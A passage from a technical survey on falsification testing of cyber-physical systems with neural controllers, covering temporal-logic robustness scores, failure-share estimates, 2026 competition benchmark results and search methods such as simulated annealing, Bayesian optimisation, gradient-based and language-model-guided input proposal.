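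The model's estimate of 3.1 failures per million at 2,338.5 feet may be too high. The lowest score that Part-X found was −0.45 at 2,338.0 feet and −0.25 at 2,338.2 feet, so it rose by about as much as the starting altitude. If that pattern continues, even the worst input at 2,338.5 feet would clear the ground by about 0.05 feet, and the true failure share would be zero.

### The competition figures

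Part-X was the only tool with probabilistic results in the 2026 falsification competition, and its figures date from 2025. Two of the benchmarks have neural controllers. One network positions a levitating magnet, and a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, controls a steam condenser. Khandait and colleagues list these 95% confidence bounds on the share of failing inputs:

| Benchmark | Input signal | Trials with a failure | Bounds on the share |
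|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | format chosen by the tool's team | 10 of 10 | 48.4% to 88.0% |
| Magnet | three constant segments | 10 of 10 | 0 to 13.6% |
| Magnet, second requirement | three constant segments | 10 of 10 | 0 to 1.2% |
| Steam condenser | format chosen by the tool's team | none | 0 to 0 |
| Steam condenser | 20 constant segments | none | 0 to 0.0027% |

Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these results in depth, but other numbers in their report allow a check. If at least 48.4% of the magnet's inputs failed, random sampling would need about two simulations on average to find a failure. Part-X needed 15.2, even though it spreads its first 20 inputs over the whole box. The 48.4% lower bound is therefore probably much too high.

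Some upper bounds are too low. In two benchmarks with the fixed input format, Part-X found failures in all ten trials and the competition's independent program confirmed them, but the upper bound is zero. One benchmark requires a car to stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The other requires five cars in a row to all stay more than 7.5 apart for 50 seconds.

Failing inputs make up a share above zero in both examples, because uniform sampling found some. It would have no chance of hitting a few isolated points, whose share is exactly zero. It found a violation of the gear requirement in all ten trials, after an average of 74 simulations, which suggests that roughly 1.4% of inputs fail. For the five cars, it found a violation in six of ten trials. Counting 1,500 simulations for each unsuccessful trial, that is six failures in about 8,400 simulations, or 0.07%.

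The error may come from how Part-X computes its bounds. In the F-16 tests, Pedrielli and colleagues computed them from the variation in estimates between repetitions. If the competition's bounds were computed the same way, ten estimates of zero would put both bounds at zero, because the average and the variation are both zero. The interval would then measure how closely the repetitions agree, even though they could all be wrong in the same way.

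A trial can turn up a failing input and still produce an estimate of zero for the share of inputs that fail, because the estimate comes from fitted models, which can smooth over a small pocket of failures. This is likely in both benchmarks. The gear requirement depends only on which gear is engaged, so its score jumps instead of changing smoothly. The five-car benchmark has 40 input dimensions (20 throttle values and 20 brake values). Halving each dimension once would produce 2⁴⁰ regions, more than a trillion, but Part-X simulates at most 2,000 inputs per trial.

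The upper bound of zero for the steam condenser is therefore not evidence that no input fails. Uniform sampling provides a weaker bound, but a safer one because it needs no assumption about how the score varies. With the fixed input format, uniform sampling found no failures in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each, so with 95% confidence at most 0.02% of inputs in that format fail.

### A share of inputs and a probability in use

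The failing share is the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the permitted box fails. Pedrielli and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability that a failing input exists. The F-16 results contradict this reading, because failing inputs certainly exist at 2,300 feet, yet their share is 687 per million.

Pilots and drivers don't choose inputs uniformly from the box, so failing inputs could fill 0.1% of it and account for 20% of real situations, or for none. The failing share of the box also depends on how engineers describe the inputs. For the same network and requirement, blind sampling took an average of 39 simulations to find a magnet failure with the freer input format and 277 with three constant segments. Neither average measures how often the magnet would fail in a real device.

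To estimate the probability of failure in use, an engineer needs the distribution of inputs in use. The engineer can then add up the probabilities of the regions that Part-X marks as violating, instead of their volumes. If the engineer knows only that no input is more than M times as likely in use as under uniform sampling, a cruder bound is M times the violating share of the input space. For the F-16 at 2,300 feet, M = 10 would give a failure probability of at most about 0.7%.

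M can be very large when there are many inputs. If each of the 40 throttle and brake values in the five-car benchmark always fell in one particular half of its range, M would be at least 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Every drive could then fail even if the failing share were only one in a trillion.

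## How do scores guide the search for failures of neural controllers?

An engineer who wants to repair a controller needs an example of a failure more than an estimate of how often it fails. Random sampling finds failures only by chance, and the score can help to find one sooner. If one pattern of braking by the lead car shrinks the gap to 8 metres and another shrinks it to 5.5, neither violates requirement A, but a search for violations should probably try patterns similar to the second.

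Falsification tools turn this idea into a minimisation problem. A negative score means a violation, so the tool looks for the permitted input with the lowest score and stops as soon as a score falls below zero:

1. Describe the input signal by a few numbers, its values at fixed moments called control points, and fill in the rest by interpolation.
2. Simulate the system with this input.
3. Compute the robustness of the trace.
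4. Stop if it is negative. Otherwise choose new control points and go back to step 2.

Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, in *S-TaLiRo*, describe an early toolbox that works this way, and several current tools build on it.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the example of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven control points set the throttle over 50 seconds and three set the brake, so each input is a list of ten numbers. The score is 120 minus the top speed in those first 20 seconds. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the top speed is 119.6 and the score is about 0.4. The third control point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle starts falling before the 20 seconds are over. Full throttle at all seven points raises the top speed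 to 120.2, and the score drops to about −0.2.

The control points also limit what the search can find. If a failure requires a one-second tap on the brake, no setting of three brake values spread over 50 seconds will produce it.

### Choosing the next input

A tool that accepts only improvements can get stuck at an input whose neighbours all score higher, even though a violation exists elsewhere. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2013), instead use a random walk over the inputs, guided by the score. Simulated annealing is a common version. It proposes a random change to the current input and always accepts a lower score. It accepts a higher one with probability

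e^(−(new score − current score)/T)

where T is a "temperature" that the tool lowers during the search.

Suppose the current input scores 3 for requirement A, the proposed one scores 3.5, and T is 1. The probability of acceptance is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The tool draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.42, which is below 0.61, so it moves to the worse input. Its next proposals start from there and may reach a violation that was not among the old input's neighbours. Late in the search, when T is 0.1, the probability of accepting the same step would be e^(−5), or about 0.007. If the scores were in centimetres instead of metres, the difference would be 50 instead of 0.5, and the engineer would have to multiply T by 100 to get the same search.

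Bayesian optimisation fits a Gaussian process to every score so far, as Part-X does, whereas simulated annealing keeps only its current position. Suppose the model predicts a score of 2 for one untested input, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a score of 4 for another, with a standard deviation of 3. The first has the lower predicted score, but its chance of scoring below zero is only about 0.003%, compared with 9% for the second. A tool that picks the input most likely to produce a violation in the next simulation therefore chooses the second.

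Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) write in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* that Bayesian optimisation has two weaknesses: it models how the score depends on the control points but not how the system moves, and it performs poorly with many control points.

### Using the derivatives of the whole loop

Both of these methods treat the system as a black box. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) also uses derivatives, including those of the neural network. Its method starts from one simulated trace and finds the critical time, which is the moment that determines the score. It also finds the nearest state at which the deciding predicate would change its truth value, then works out how to change the input to move the trace toward that state.

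The method needs linear approximations of the closed loop along the trace. A matrix A(t) describes how a small change in the state affects the state's rate of change, and B(t) does the same for a small change in the input. Simulink can compute both for a model that contains a network, so the engineer needn't know the network's equations. However, the activation functions must be smooth, which rules out the popular ReLU unless the method is extended.

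The calculation starts at the critical time, where λ is the difference between the actual and target states, and runs backward in time according to dλ/dt = −Aᵀλ. At each time t, λ measures how much a small change in the state would affect the final distance. The method then changes the input at each moment by −h·Bᵀλ, where h is a step size, and clips the result to the permitted range.

In the cruise-controller trace, requirement A has its critical time at second 3, when the gap is 8 metres and the boundary is 5, so λ is 3. Suppose the controller corrects any deviation in the gap at a rate of 20% per second (A = −0.2), and the input is a change in the lead car's speed (B = 1). Going backward in time, λ shrinks from 3 at second 3 to 1.65 at second 0, because the controller has more time to correct an early change. With h = 0.5, the method reduces the lead car's speed by an amount that rises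 from 0.8 metres per second at the start to 1.5 at second 3. This shrinks the gap at second 3 by 2.6 metres, so the score falls from 3 to about 0.4.

Repeating this with the same h gives scores of about 0.05 and then 0.006, but never a negative score. The method minimises the squared distance to the boundary, so its steps shrink as the trace gets closer. Yaghoubi and Fainekos increase h after each success, which can move the trace across the boundary, but they also recommend combining the method with a global search that supplies new starting points.

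### A levitating magnet and a steam condenser

In the falsification competition's magnet benchmark, a network adjusts the current in a coil to hold a magnet at a reference position above it. The search chooses the reference, which may lie anywhere from 1 to 3. Write e for the distance between the magnet and the reference, and c for the permitted error, 0.005 + 0.03·|Ref|. The standard requirement is then

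G[1,37](e > c → F[0,2] G[0,1] (e < c))

The formula requires that whenever the magnet is outside the permitted error between seconds 1 and 37, it must begin a full second inside it within two seconds. When the reference is 2, the permitted error is 0.065. The horizon is 37 + 2 + 1 = 40 seconds, which is also the length of the simulation.

A second version replaces 0.03 with 0.04. This permits larger errors, so every run that violates it also violates the standard version, and violations are harder to find. The third requirement describes the first three seconds in more detail, with the reference between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must rise above 3.2 within one second. It must then stay between 1.75 and 2.25 for half a second, starting between seconds 1 and 1.5. From second 2 to second 3, it must stay between 1.825 and 2.175.

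The steam condenser benchmark comes from Yaghoubi and Fainekos. The steam flow may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the requirement G[30,35](87 ≤ pressure ≤ 87.5) covers the last five seconds of a 35-second run.

### The 2026 results

Each tool had ten trials per requirement and could run up to 1,500 simulations in each. In the free format, the team chose the shape of the input signal, but jumps in the magnet's reference had to be at least three seconds apart. In the fixed format, the reference had exactly three constant segments. Five search tools have results for the magnet:

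- **ARIsTEO** fits a fast approximate model, searches that, and checks what it finds on the real one.
- **ATheNA** applies simulated annealing to a weighted average of the score and a hint written by an engineer.
- **ForeSee** scores parts of the formula separately.
- **ConBO-LS** uses Bayesian optimisation and shares one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model.
- **GLLMPro** asks a language model for inputs.

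The table shows the successful trials out of ten that Khandait and colleagues report for each magnet requirement, with the mean number of simulations in brackets:

| Method | Standard, free | 0.04, free | First 3 s, free | Standard, fixed | 0.04, fixed | First 3 s, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | not run | not run | 10 (277.2) | not run | 8 (457.1) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 0 | 0 | 10 (129.2) | 4 (357.8) | 10 (141.5) |
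| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 0 | 0 | 10 (52.9) | 1 (305.0) | 10 (227.6) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 9 (326.1) | 0 | 10 (126.6) | 5 (808.8) | 0 |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 0 | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 10 (143.7) |
| GLLMPro | not run | not run | not run | 10 (158.2) | 10 (170.1) | not run |

The competition's checking program didn't confirm the magnet violations from ARIsTEO and ATheNA. The same thing happened a year earlier, when people inspected the inputs by hand and found them correct (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*).

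The means leave out failed trials, which makes ARIsTEO's 25.0 in the first column look better than random sampling's 38.6. If we count 1,500 simulations for each of its seven failed trials, ARIsTEO used about 3,500 simulations per violation.

On the standard requirement in the free format, no search tool did better than random sampling. Chance could explain part of this. The number of random simulations before the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so random sampling's mean of 38.6 over ten trials has a standard error of about 12. ForeSee's 72.9 may differ from that only by chance, but ConBO-LS's 366.9 almost certainly reflects a real difference. The teams also chose different input signals, which may matter as much as the search method.

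In the fixed format, failures of the standard requirement are rarer, and all five tools needed fewer simulations than random sampling. ATheNA was the fastest, but its search for this requirement gives the score a weight of only 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to the engineer's hint to lower the reference at second 20. ConBO-LS, which needed 75.9 simulations, is better evidence that the score helps, because it had no such hint.

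The tools differ most on the version with 0.04. In the free format, ForeSee succeeded in nine trials, while ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS failed in all of theirs. In the fixed format, only GLLMPro succeeded in all ten trials. No method was best on all the magnet requirements, so an engineer with an unfamiliar controller has good reason to run random sampling first and then more than one kind of search.

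### The condenser that no tool broke

ARIsTEO, ATheNA, ForeSee and ConBO-LS found no violation of the condenser requirement in either format, and FalCAuN found none in the free format. The zeros in the condenser's row line up with the search tools, so the competition apparently never ran random sampling on the condenser. The 0.02% bound on the share of condenser inputs that fail assumed 15,000 random simulations, so no data support it.

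The requirement can nevertheless fail. Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested it with the same input range, giving each of 50 runs a limit of 60 seconds:

| Search | Runs with a violation | Mean simulations | Mean lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0843 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 | 0.0503 |
| Random sampling with derivatives | 50 of 50 | 87 | −0.0018 |
| Simulated annealing with derivatives | 50 of 50 | 62 | −0.0016 |

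The 50 random runs found no failure in 30,000 simulations. If the runs were independent, inputs sampled this way fail less than about 0.01% of the time. Simulated annealing used the score and got closer to a violation than random sampling did, but it did not find one. Using derivatives made each simulation take about twice as long, but the search still finished in a quarter of the time or less.

Searching with the derivatives wasn't sufficient either. From three constant steam flows, the search reduced the score from about 0.2 to between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and then stalled, much as in the cruise-controller example. It found violations only when combined with a global search.

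FReaK, which didn't enter in 2026, also found violations of the condenser requirement in all ten trials in 2025, after 45 simulations on average in the free format. It learns an approximately linear model of the system, computes which states that model can reach, and solves for the trace with the lowest score. Both successful methods combined the score with information about how the system responds to its input. The score alone measures how close a run came to failing, but when failures are this rare, the search also needs information about which change to the input would bring the next run closer.

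### Rewarding every step of a run

The searches described so far get one number per simulation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards while it acts, so it can get a number after every step. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent observes the system's output, chooses the next piece of the input, and receives a reward calculated from the formula.

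CRLFal uses causation monitoring to compute the reward, so the reward at each step reflects that step's own contribution to a violation. It trains an actor network, which selects the next input based on the current output, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow from that input. The actor learns to select inputs for which the critic's estimate is high.

CRLFal has no results for the magnet or the condenser, but it did well on the five-car requirement with three nested temporal operators, which is hard to violate. Random sampling found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each, while CRLFal succeeded in eight of ten trials with a limit of 100 simulations. Training is wasteful when failures are common, as with a requirement about third gear, where CRLFal needed 13 simulations on average and random sampling needed 1.5.

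### A language model that proposes inputs

GLLMPro prompts GPT-5, a language model, with the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight new inputs at a time. The tool discards any that are invalid or already tested, simulates the rest, and adds their scores to the next prompt.

For the requirement that the car's speed stay below 120, GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation in all ten trials. Random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations. Scores can't have guided GLLMPro's first simulation, because none existed yet. The model must have used the names "throttle" and "brake", or perhaps training data about the benchmark, which has been public for years.

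Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues separated these influences in a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier. With a smaller model that saw only numbered inputs and their scores, the search for a speed violation succeeded in nine of ten trials and took 25 simulations on average. With the formula and the signal names, it succeeded in all ten and averaged 1.4 simulations. The scores were useful by themselves, but the names helped much more. Adding output values and the critical time of each trace helped on harder requirements. For a requirement that limits the speed in the first eight seconds if the engine speed stays low, successes rose from nine trials to ten, and the mean fell from 51 simulations to 9.

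With a stronger language model, LLM-Falsifier needed the fewest simulations or tied for the fewest on 14 of 21 requirements, but most of the neural-controller requirements were not among them. With a limit of 100 simulations, it found a violation of the standard magnet requirement in one of ten trials and never found one for the 0.04 version or the condenser. If random sampling violates the standard magnet requirement once in 38.6 simulations on average, 100 random simulations would find a violation about 93% of the time. The name "reference position" gives the language model little information about which sequence of positions will make the neural controller violate the requirement.

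It did break the magnet's three-second requirement on the first simulation in every trial. But the smaller model did the same without any names or formula, so this success doesn't show that it understood the magnet. A habit of starting at a corner or in the middle of the permitted range would explain it. (Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also list random sampling as failing on four requirements, including this one, for which the competition didn't run it in that format.)

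The stronger language model took about 82 seconds per proposal on the car benchmark. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's condenser simulation took about 0.1 seconds per run, so random sampling could run about 800 of those simulations in the time the model takes to make one proposal. A language model makes more sense when each simulation takes minutes or hours.

### Learning the dynamics

Kötz and colleagues get more out of each simulation by learning equations for the system from the recorded traces. Their method has five steps:

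1. Simulate the system with a random input that jumps between its lowest and highest permitted values.
2. Train a neural network to predict the rate of change of the state, so that solving the resulting differential equation reproduces the recorded traces.
3. Replace this network with a short algebraic formula that behaves almost the same.
4. Compute the input that gives the formula's trace the lowest score. Smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum make the score differentiable.
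5. Simulate the real system with that input. If it doesn't violate the requirement, add the new trace to the data and go back to step 2.

Step 5 is essential because the learned equations are inexact and can predict violations that the real system doesn't produce. In one run they predicted a score of −2.13, but the real score was −2.01.

With at most ten simulations per trial, the method broke the standard magnet requirement in all ten trials after an average of 3.0 simulations, and the 0.04 version in all ten after an average of 2.4. It broke the three-second requirement in six trials, after an average of 4.8. Most competition tools need far more simulations, but the comparison isn't fair for the first two requirements. Kötz and colleagues let the reference change every 0.2 seconds, and they report that the violations come from changing it so rapidly that the magnet never settles. Even an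 excellent controller would fail under those conditions. The competition's free format requires at least three seconds between jumps, which is just enough for the magnet to use its two seconds to settle and then stay settled for one.

The learned equations also have to fit the system. The method doesn't yet handle controllers that switch between modes, so Kötz and colleagues tested it only on the magnet.

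### Looking inside the network

The score depends only on the system's output. Two braking patterns may both leave the cruise controller with a smallest gap of 8 metres, even though one uses the same part of the network as every earlier test and the other activates neurons that no earlier test activated. A search guided only by the score ranks the two patterns equally, even if those new neurons cause the failure.

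*FalsifAI* (2023) adds coverage, a measure of how much of the network's behavior the tests have exercised. An ordinary coverage criterion for an image classifier might be whether each neuron has been active for at least one image. A controller runs repeatedly during one simulation, so *FalsifAI* proposes eight criteria that take time into account. Some concern whether a neuron becomes active during the run, others whether it stays active for a given duration, and others how its activity changes over time.

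*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a search with two loops. The outer loop keeps a queue of promising inputs and prioritizes those that increase coverage, so that the inner loop has varied starting points. The inner loop takes an input from the queue and looks for similar inputs with lower scores, which are closer to a violation.

High coverage isn't evidence of safety. The same neuron can be active for three seconds in both a safe run and a collision, so tests can meet all eight criteria without including the combination of activity that causes a failure.

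### When a search finds nothing

A failed search proves little, since five tools failed to break a condenser requirement that two other methods had broken every time. The magnet's three-second requirement is an even clearer example. ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS found a violation in all 30 of their trials in the fixed format and in none of their 30 trials in the free format. The free format also permits a reference with three long constant segments, so the violations were available there too, but the tools missed them.

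Theory gives little reassurance about a search of limited length, such as 1,500 simulations. Simulated annealing converges to the lowest score under certain conditions, and *Convergence proofs for Simulated Annealing falsification of safety properties* (Abbas and Fainekos, 2012) addresses cases that earlier proofs didn't cover. But these results describe only what happens as the number of simulations grows without limit.

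Random sampling can bound the share of inputs that cause failure. If 1,500 independent random inputs cause none, that share is at most 0.2% with 95% confidence. A guided search of the same length gives no such bound, because it chooses later inputs based on earlier scores and may spend 1,400 simulations in one small region that contains no failures. Any random part of the search can still support a bound. ConBO-LS, for example, begins each trial with 100 sampled points. If these points are uniform and independent, and ten trials find no failure, their 1,000 initial simulations support a bound of 0.3%. The thousands of later simulations don't tighten that bound.

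### Why found failures don't count as random samples

A violation found by search disproves the claim that no permitted input fails, and the engineer can replay it to find the fault. But the proportion of failures among the inputs that a search tried is almost useless for estimating how often the system fails. For the speed requirement, all ten of GLLMPro's simulations failed, yet the 15,000 random simulations without a failure put the share of failing inputs at 0.02% or less.

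*Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method* describes a search that draws inputs from a probability distribution and uses the scores to shift that distribution toward likely failures. When estimating how often failures occur, the engineer can correct for this shift with importance sampling. If the shifted distribution makes a failing input 1,000 times as likely as the original one did, that failure should count as a thousandth of a failure. The correction requires both probabilities, and the shifted distribution must still be able to produce every failing input. Inputs suggested by a language model or an engineer's hint come without these probabilities, so they can't be corrected this way.

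Stopping at the first failure biases the estimated failure rate, even when every input is random. Suppose 2.6% of inputs fail, about the rate that random sampling suggests for the magnet in the free format. A trial that ends at its first failure after n simulations gives an estimate of 1/n. A few trials with very small n raise the average of these estimates to about 9.7%, almost four times the true rate. Dividing total failures by total simulations removes most of this bias. For the magnet, that gives 10 failures in 386 simulations, or 2.6%.

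## When does the score mislead, and do other scores do better?

The sign of the standard robustness score matches the verdict whenever the score isn't zero. But a search for failures spends nearly all its time comparing runs that satisfy the requirement, which all have the same sign. Only the size of the score can then guide the search, and it is much less reliable than the sign.

### A large unit hides a small one

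One of the competition's requirements for a car with an automatic transmission is

G[0,30](ω < 3000) → G[0,4](v < 35)

Suppose the road speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds if the engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. "If a, then b" is equivalent to "not a, or b", so the score is the larger of two numbers, which are the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the top road speed in the first four seconds. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car's top speed in the first four seconds is 20, the score is max(400, 15) = 400.

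Another input might bring the car to a speed of 30, much closer to the limit, but the score would still be max(400, 5) = 400. With a top speed of 20, road speed has no effect on the score until the engine's peak drops to 3,015 rpm. Until then, the search can reduce the score only by lowering the engine speed. The easiest way to do that is to use less throttle, but this also slows the car down, and a violation needs a fast start.

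This is the scale problem. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) point out in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* that using rotations per hour would make it worse, turning the 400 into 24,000.

An obvious remedy is normalisation, which divides each margin by a typical size. Dividing by the thresholds gives 400/3,000 = 0.13 for engine speed and 15/35 = 0.43 for road speed. The score stays sound, but "or" still keeps only the larger number. The score is therefore 0.43, and it now responds to road speed but no longer to engine speed, which the search also has to lower.

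The best constants are also hard to guess. The paper on the search tool ForeSee tests the requirement G[0,30](v < 135 ∧ ω < 4780) with road speed v in different units. Multiplying road speed by 100 makes it about as large as engine speed ω, but a search using the standard score then never found a violation. The search did best with road speed divided by 10 or 100. The road speed limit is probably the easier of the two to break, and shrinking its margin makes it the smaller of the two margins, which is the one the score uses.

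The way an engineer writes the formula matters too. Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, give the example of a car that must stay below 50 in third gear or lower and below 200 in higher gears. Suppose it drives at 40 in second gear, so the condition "third gear or lower" has a margin of 1:

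- **Either-or form:** "low gear and below 50, or high gear and below 200" scores max(min(1, 10), min(−1, 160)) = 1.
- **If-then form:** "if low gear, below 50, and if high gear, below 200" scores min(max(−1, 10), max(1, 160)) = 10.

Both forms are true of the same traces. If the car speeds up to 45, the if-then score falls to 5, while the either-or score stays at 1.

### Scoring one part at a time

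Zhang and colleagues treat the choice between two parts of a formula as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find out which of several slot machines pays best. Their algorithm searches with the score of one part at a time, measures how much progress each search makes, and favours the part that leads to more progress. It handles formulas in which "always" applies to two parts joined by "and" or "or".

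ForeSee extends the idea to larger formulas. As Khandait and colleagues explain, its score, QB-Robustness, mixes numbers with true-or-false values. ForeSee chooses one part A of the formula and computes a number only for that part. For the other part, B, it computes only whether B is true:

| Formula | B is true | B is false |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A's score | −∞ |
| A or B | +∞ | A's score |

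The sign is still correct, and ForeSee never compares rpm with road speed. Take the requirement G[0,30](gear < 6 ∧ v < 130) for a car with five gears. A run that reaches fifth gear and a top speed of 100 has a standard score of min(1, 30) = 1. At a top speed of 125, the standard score is still min(1, 5) = 1. If ForeSee chooses the speed limit as A, its score falls from 30 to 5 between the two runs.

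To find a good choice, ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search. The tree's branches are the parts of the formula, and each leaf is an atomic predicate. At a leaf, ForeSee runs a short search with that predicate as A. The branch's reward is the fraction by which the search lowered the score. Lowering the speed score from 30 to 12 gives a reward of (30 − 12)/30 = 0.6, while a gear score that stays at 1 gives a reward of 0. ForeSee then mostly revisits branches with high rewards, but it adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.

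ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach, which uses the standard score, on 30 requirements. ForeSee found violations more often on 25 of them and less often on four. It did much worse on only one, a requirement whose parts are all joined by "or". Such a requirement is violated only when all its parts fail at once, so no single part is a good guide to finding a violation.

The requirement about engine speed and road speed has the same weakness. In the run with 3,400 rpm and a speed of 20, both sides of the "or" are true, so QB-Robustness is +∞ whichever side ForeSee chooses. In the competition's free format, ForeSee needed an average of 108 simulations to violate this requirement, and random sampling needed 74.

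### One moment decides the score

The standard score of an "always" formula is the smallest margin in the run, so the rest of the run has no influence on it. The table shows three 60-second runs with one reading per second, simplified from examples by Lidén Eddeland and colleagues. It compares the smallest margin with two other scores:

| Run | Margins | Smallest | Average | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
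| One dip | 3, except 1 for one second | 1 | 2.97 | 0.048 |
| Two dips | 3, except 1 for two seconds | 1 | 2.93 | 0.047 |
| One deep dip | 6, except 0.1 for one second | 0.1 | 5.90 | 0.050 |

The smallest margin is the same for one dip as for two, so a search can't use it to prefer the run that twice came close to failing. The average and the additive score both change when there is a second dip. But they also rank the run with the deep dip as the safest of the three, even though it came within 0.1 of a violation.

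The additive score of "A and B" depends on which parts are true. If both are true with margins x and y, the score is 1/(1/x + 1/y). If only one is false, the score is that part's score. If both are false, the violations add up. For an "always" formula that holds, with readings δ seconds apart, the score is

1/(δ/ρ₁ + δ/ρ₂ + …)

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the margins. A small margin adds a large term to the sum, so dangerous moments influence the score most. When both sides of an "or" are true, their margins add up. The engine-speed example then scores 400 + 15 = 415, which falls to 405 if the car reaches a speed of 30. The search can now detect the change in road speed, although it is small next to 415.

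In exchange, the additive score no longer measures a distance to violation. Writing a satisfied condition twice, joined by "and", halves its score.

Ramezani, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Two Semantics for Falsification using an Autonomous Driving Example*, study the average. If a requirement G[a,b] φ holds, its score is

(1/(b − a)) · Σ ρ(φ, tᵢ) · (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

They simulated an adaptive cruise controller with 400 combinations of acceleration and braking by the lead car. When the lead car speeds up and then hardly brakes, the distance to it keeps growing, so the margin is smallest at time 0. All such runs start alike, so they have the same standard score, and a search can't use it to choose between inputs in this flat region. The average still differs between these runs because it is lower when the cars stay closer together.

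But the average can hide how close a violation is. For requirement A, G[0,8](d ≥ 5), the cruise-controller trace has an average margin of 5.9 metres over its first eight readings. If the gap at second 3 had been 5.01 metres instead of 8, the average would still be 5.5. At 4.99 metres, the requirement fails and the score drops from 5.5 to a negative number. In a small test by Jeannin, Chen and colleagues (*Work-in-Progress*), a search for a projectile that hits a forbidden area took 49 simulations with the average and 26 with the standard score.

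Engineers can also create flat scores by accident. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues warn that if a test model outputs only a true-or-false signal for the whole requirement, any formula about that signal has only two possible scores.

### Smoothing can reverse the sign

The minimum also has kinks, which are a problem for methods that use derivatives. With margins of 3 and 4, only the 3 affects the minimum, so the derivative is 1 for the smaller margin and 0 for the larger. If the margins are equal, the derivative doesn't exist. Smooth scores replace the minimum and maximum with functions that have derivatives everywhere. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *GradSTL*, use

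max_γ(a, b) = γ · ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))

min_γ(a, b) = −max_γ(−a, −b)

where γ controls the amount of smoothing. With γ = 1, the derivatives for margins of 3 and 4 are 0.73 and 0.27, so both margins influence the next step. As γ approaches 0, the functions approach the ordinary maximum and minimum.

The smooth minimum is always a little too low. Suppose γ is 0.1 and two conditions both hold with a margin of 0.05. Their conjunction scores

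min_γ(0.05, 0.05) = 0.05 − 0.1 · ln 2 ≈ −0.019

The score is negative although both conditions are true. The smooth maximum makes the opposite error. If two conditions both fail by 0.05, their "or" scores +0.019, and a search that relies on the sign would miss the failure.

The error can grow with the length of the trace. For n equal margins it is γ · ln n, or about 0.69 for 1,000 readings with γ = 0.1. A search can still use the smooth score to choose inputs, as long as it uses the ordinary rules to decide whether a run has failed.

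### Conditions that never arise

Requirement B is that whenever the gap falls below 10 metres, it must recover within two seconds. Suppose that the gap falls below 10 metres in only 20 of 1,000 runs, and that 5 of those 20 violate B. The estimated probability of satisfying B is 99.5%, but the controller recovered in time in only 75% of the runs where it had to recover. If the gap had never fallen below 10 metres, the estimate would be 100% and would contain no information about recovery.

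An implication is vacuously satisfied when its condition never arises, and its score can then be large for an irrelevant reason. In the engine-speed example, the score of 400 measures how far the engine was from meeting the condition, not how safely the car was driving.

For estimates, the engineer can fix this by adding a second monitor that checks whether the condition occurred, here F[0,6](d < 10). The engineer can then also report the failure rate among only the runs where the condition occurred.

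A search has to make the condition true before it can violate the rest. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues therefore multiply the condition's score by a constant in their additive rule for implications, so that making the condition true lowers the score more. One of their requirements for the automatic transmission is

G[0,20]((gear = 4 ∧ throttle > 45 ∧ throttle < 50) → ω < 3500)

The condition holds only in fourth gear and within a narrow range of throttle positions. Each score was tested in 20 attempts of up to 1,000 simulations each. The search found a violation in 19 attempts with the additive score, and in none with the standard score or a score that keeps only the sign. The test doesn't separate the effect of the multiplication from that of the other additive rules.

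### A good score for a dangerous drive

A score can only reflect the danger that the formula describes. "No collision" is a natural requirement for a cruise controller, but a car can follow far too closely for a whole run without a collision if the driver ahead never brakes hard. Ramezani and colleagues therefore require the gap to exceed the distance at which the car could still stop in time:

d_min = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

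Here v is the car's own speed and u is the lead car's speed. The response time t is 0.1 seconds, during which the car may still accelerate at a = 3 m/s². It then brakes at b = 2.5 m/s², while the lead car brakes at c = 3 m/s². If the result is negative, d_min is 0.

When both cars drive at 30 metres per second, d_min is 36.6 metres. A car following 20 metres behind scores 20 for "the gap is above 0" and −16.6 for "the gap is above d_min". Ramezani and colleagues also find that violations of the stricter requirement are much easier to search for. Such a violation means a collision might be unavoidable if the lead car brakes hard, not that one occurred.

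A requirement can also be too strict. The controller aims for a distance of 10 + 1.4v, or 52 metres at this speed. Ramezani and colleagues don't require that distance, because whenever the controller is holding it, any braking by the lead car would cause a violation.

### What keeps a score sound

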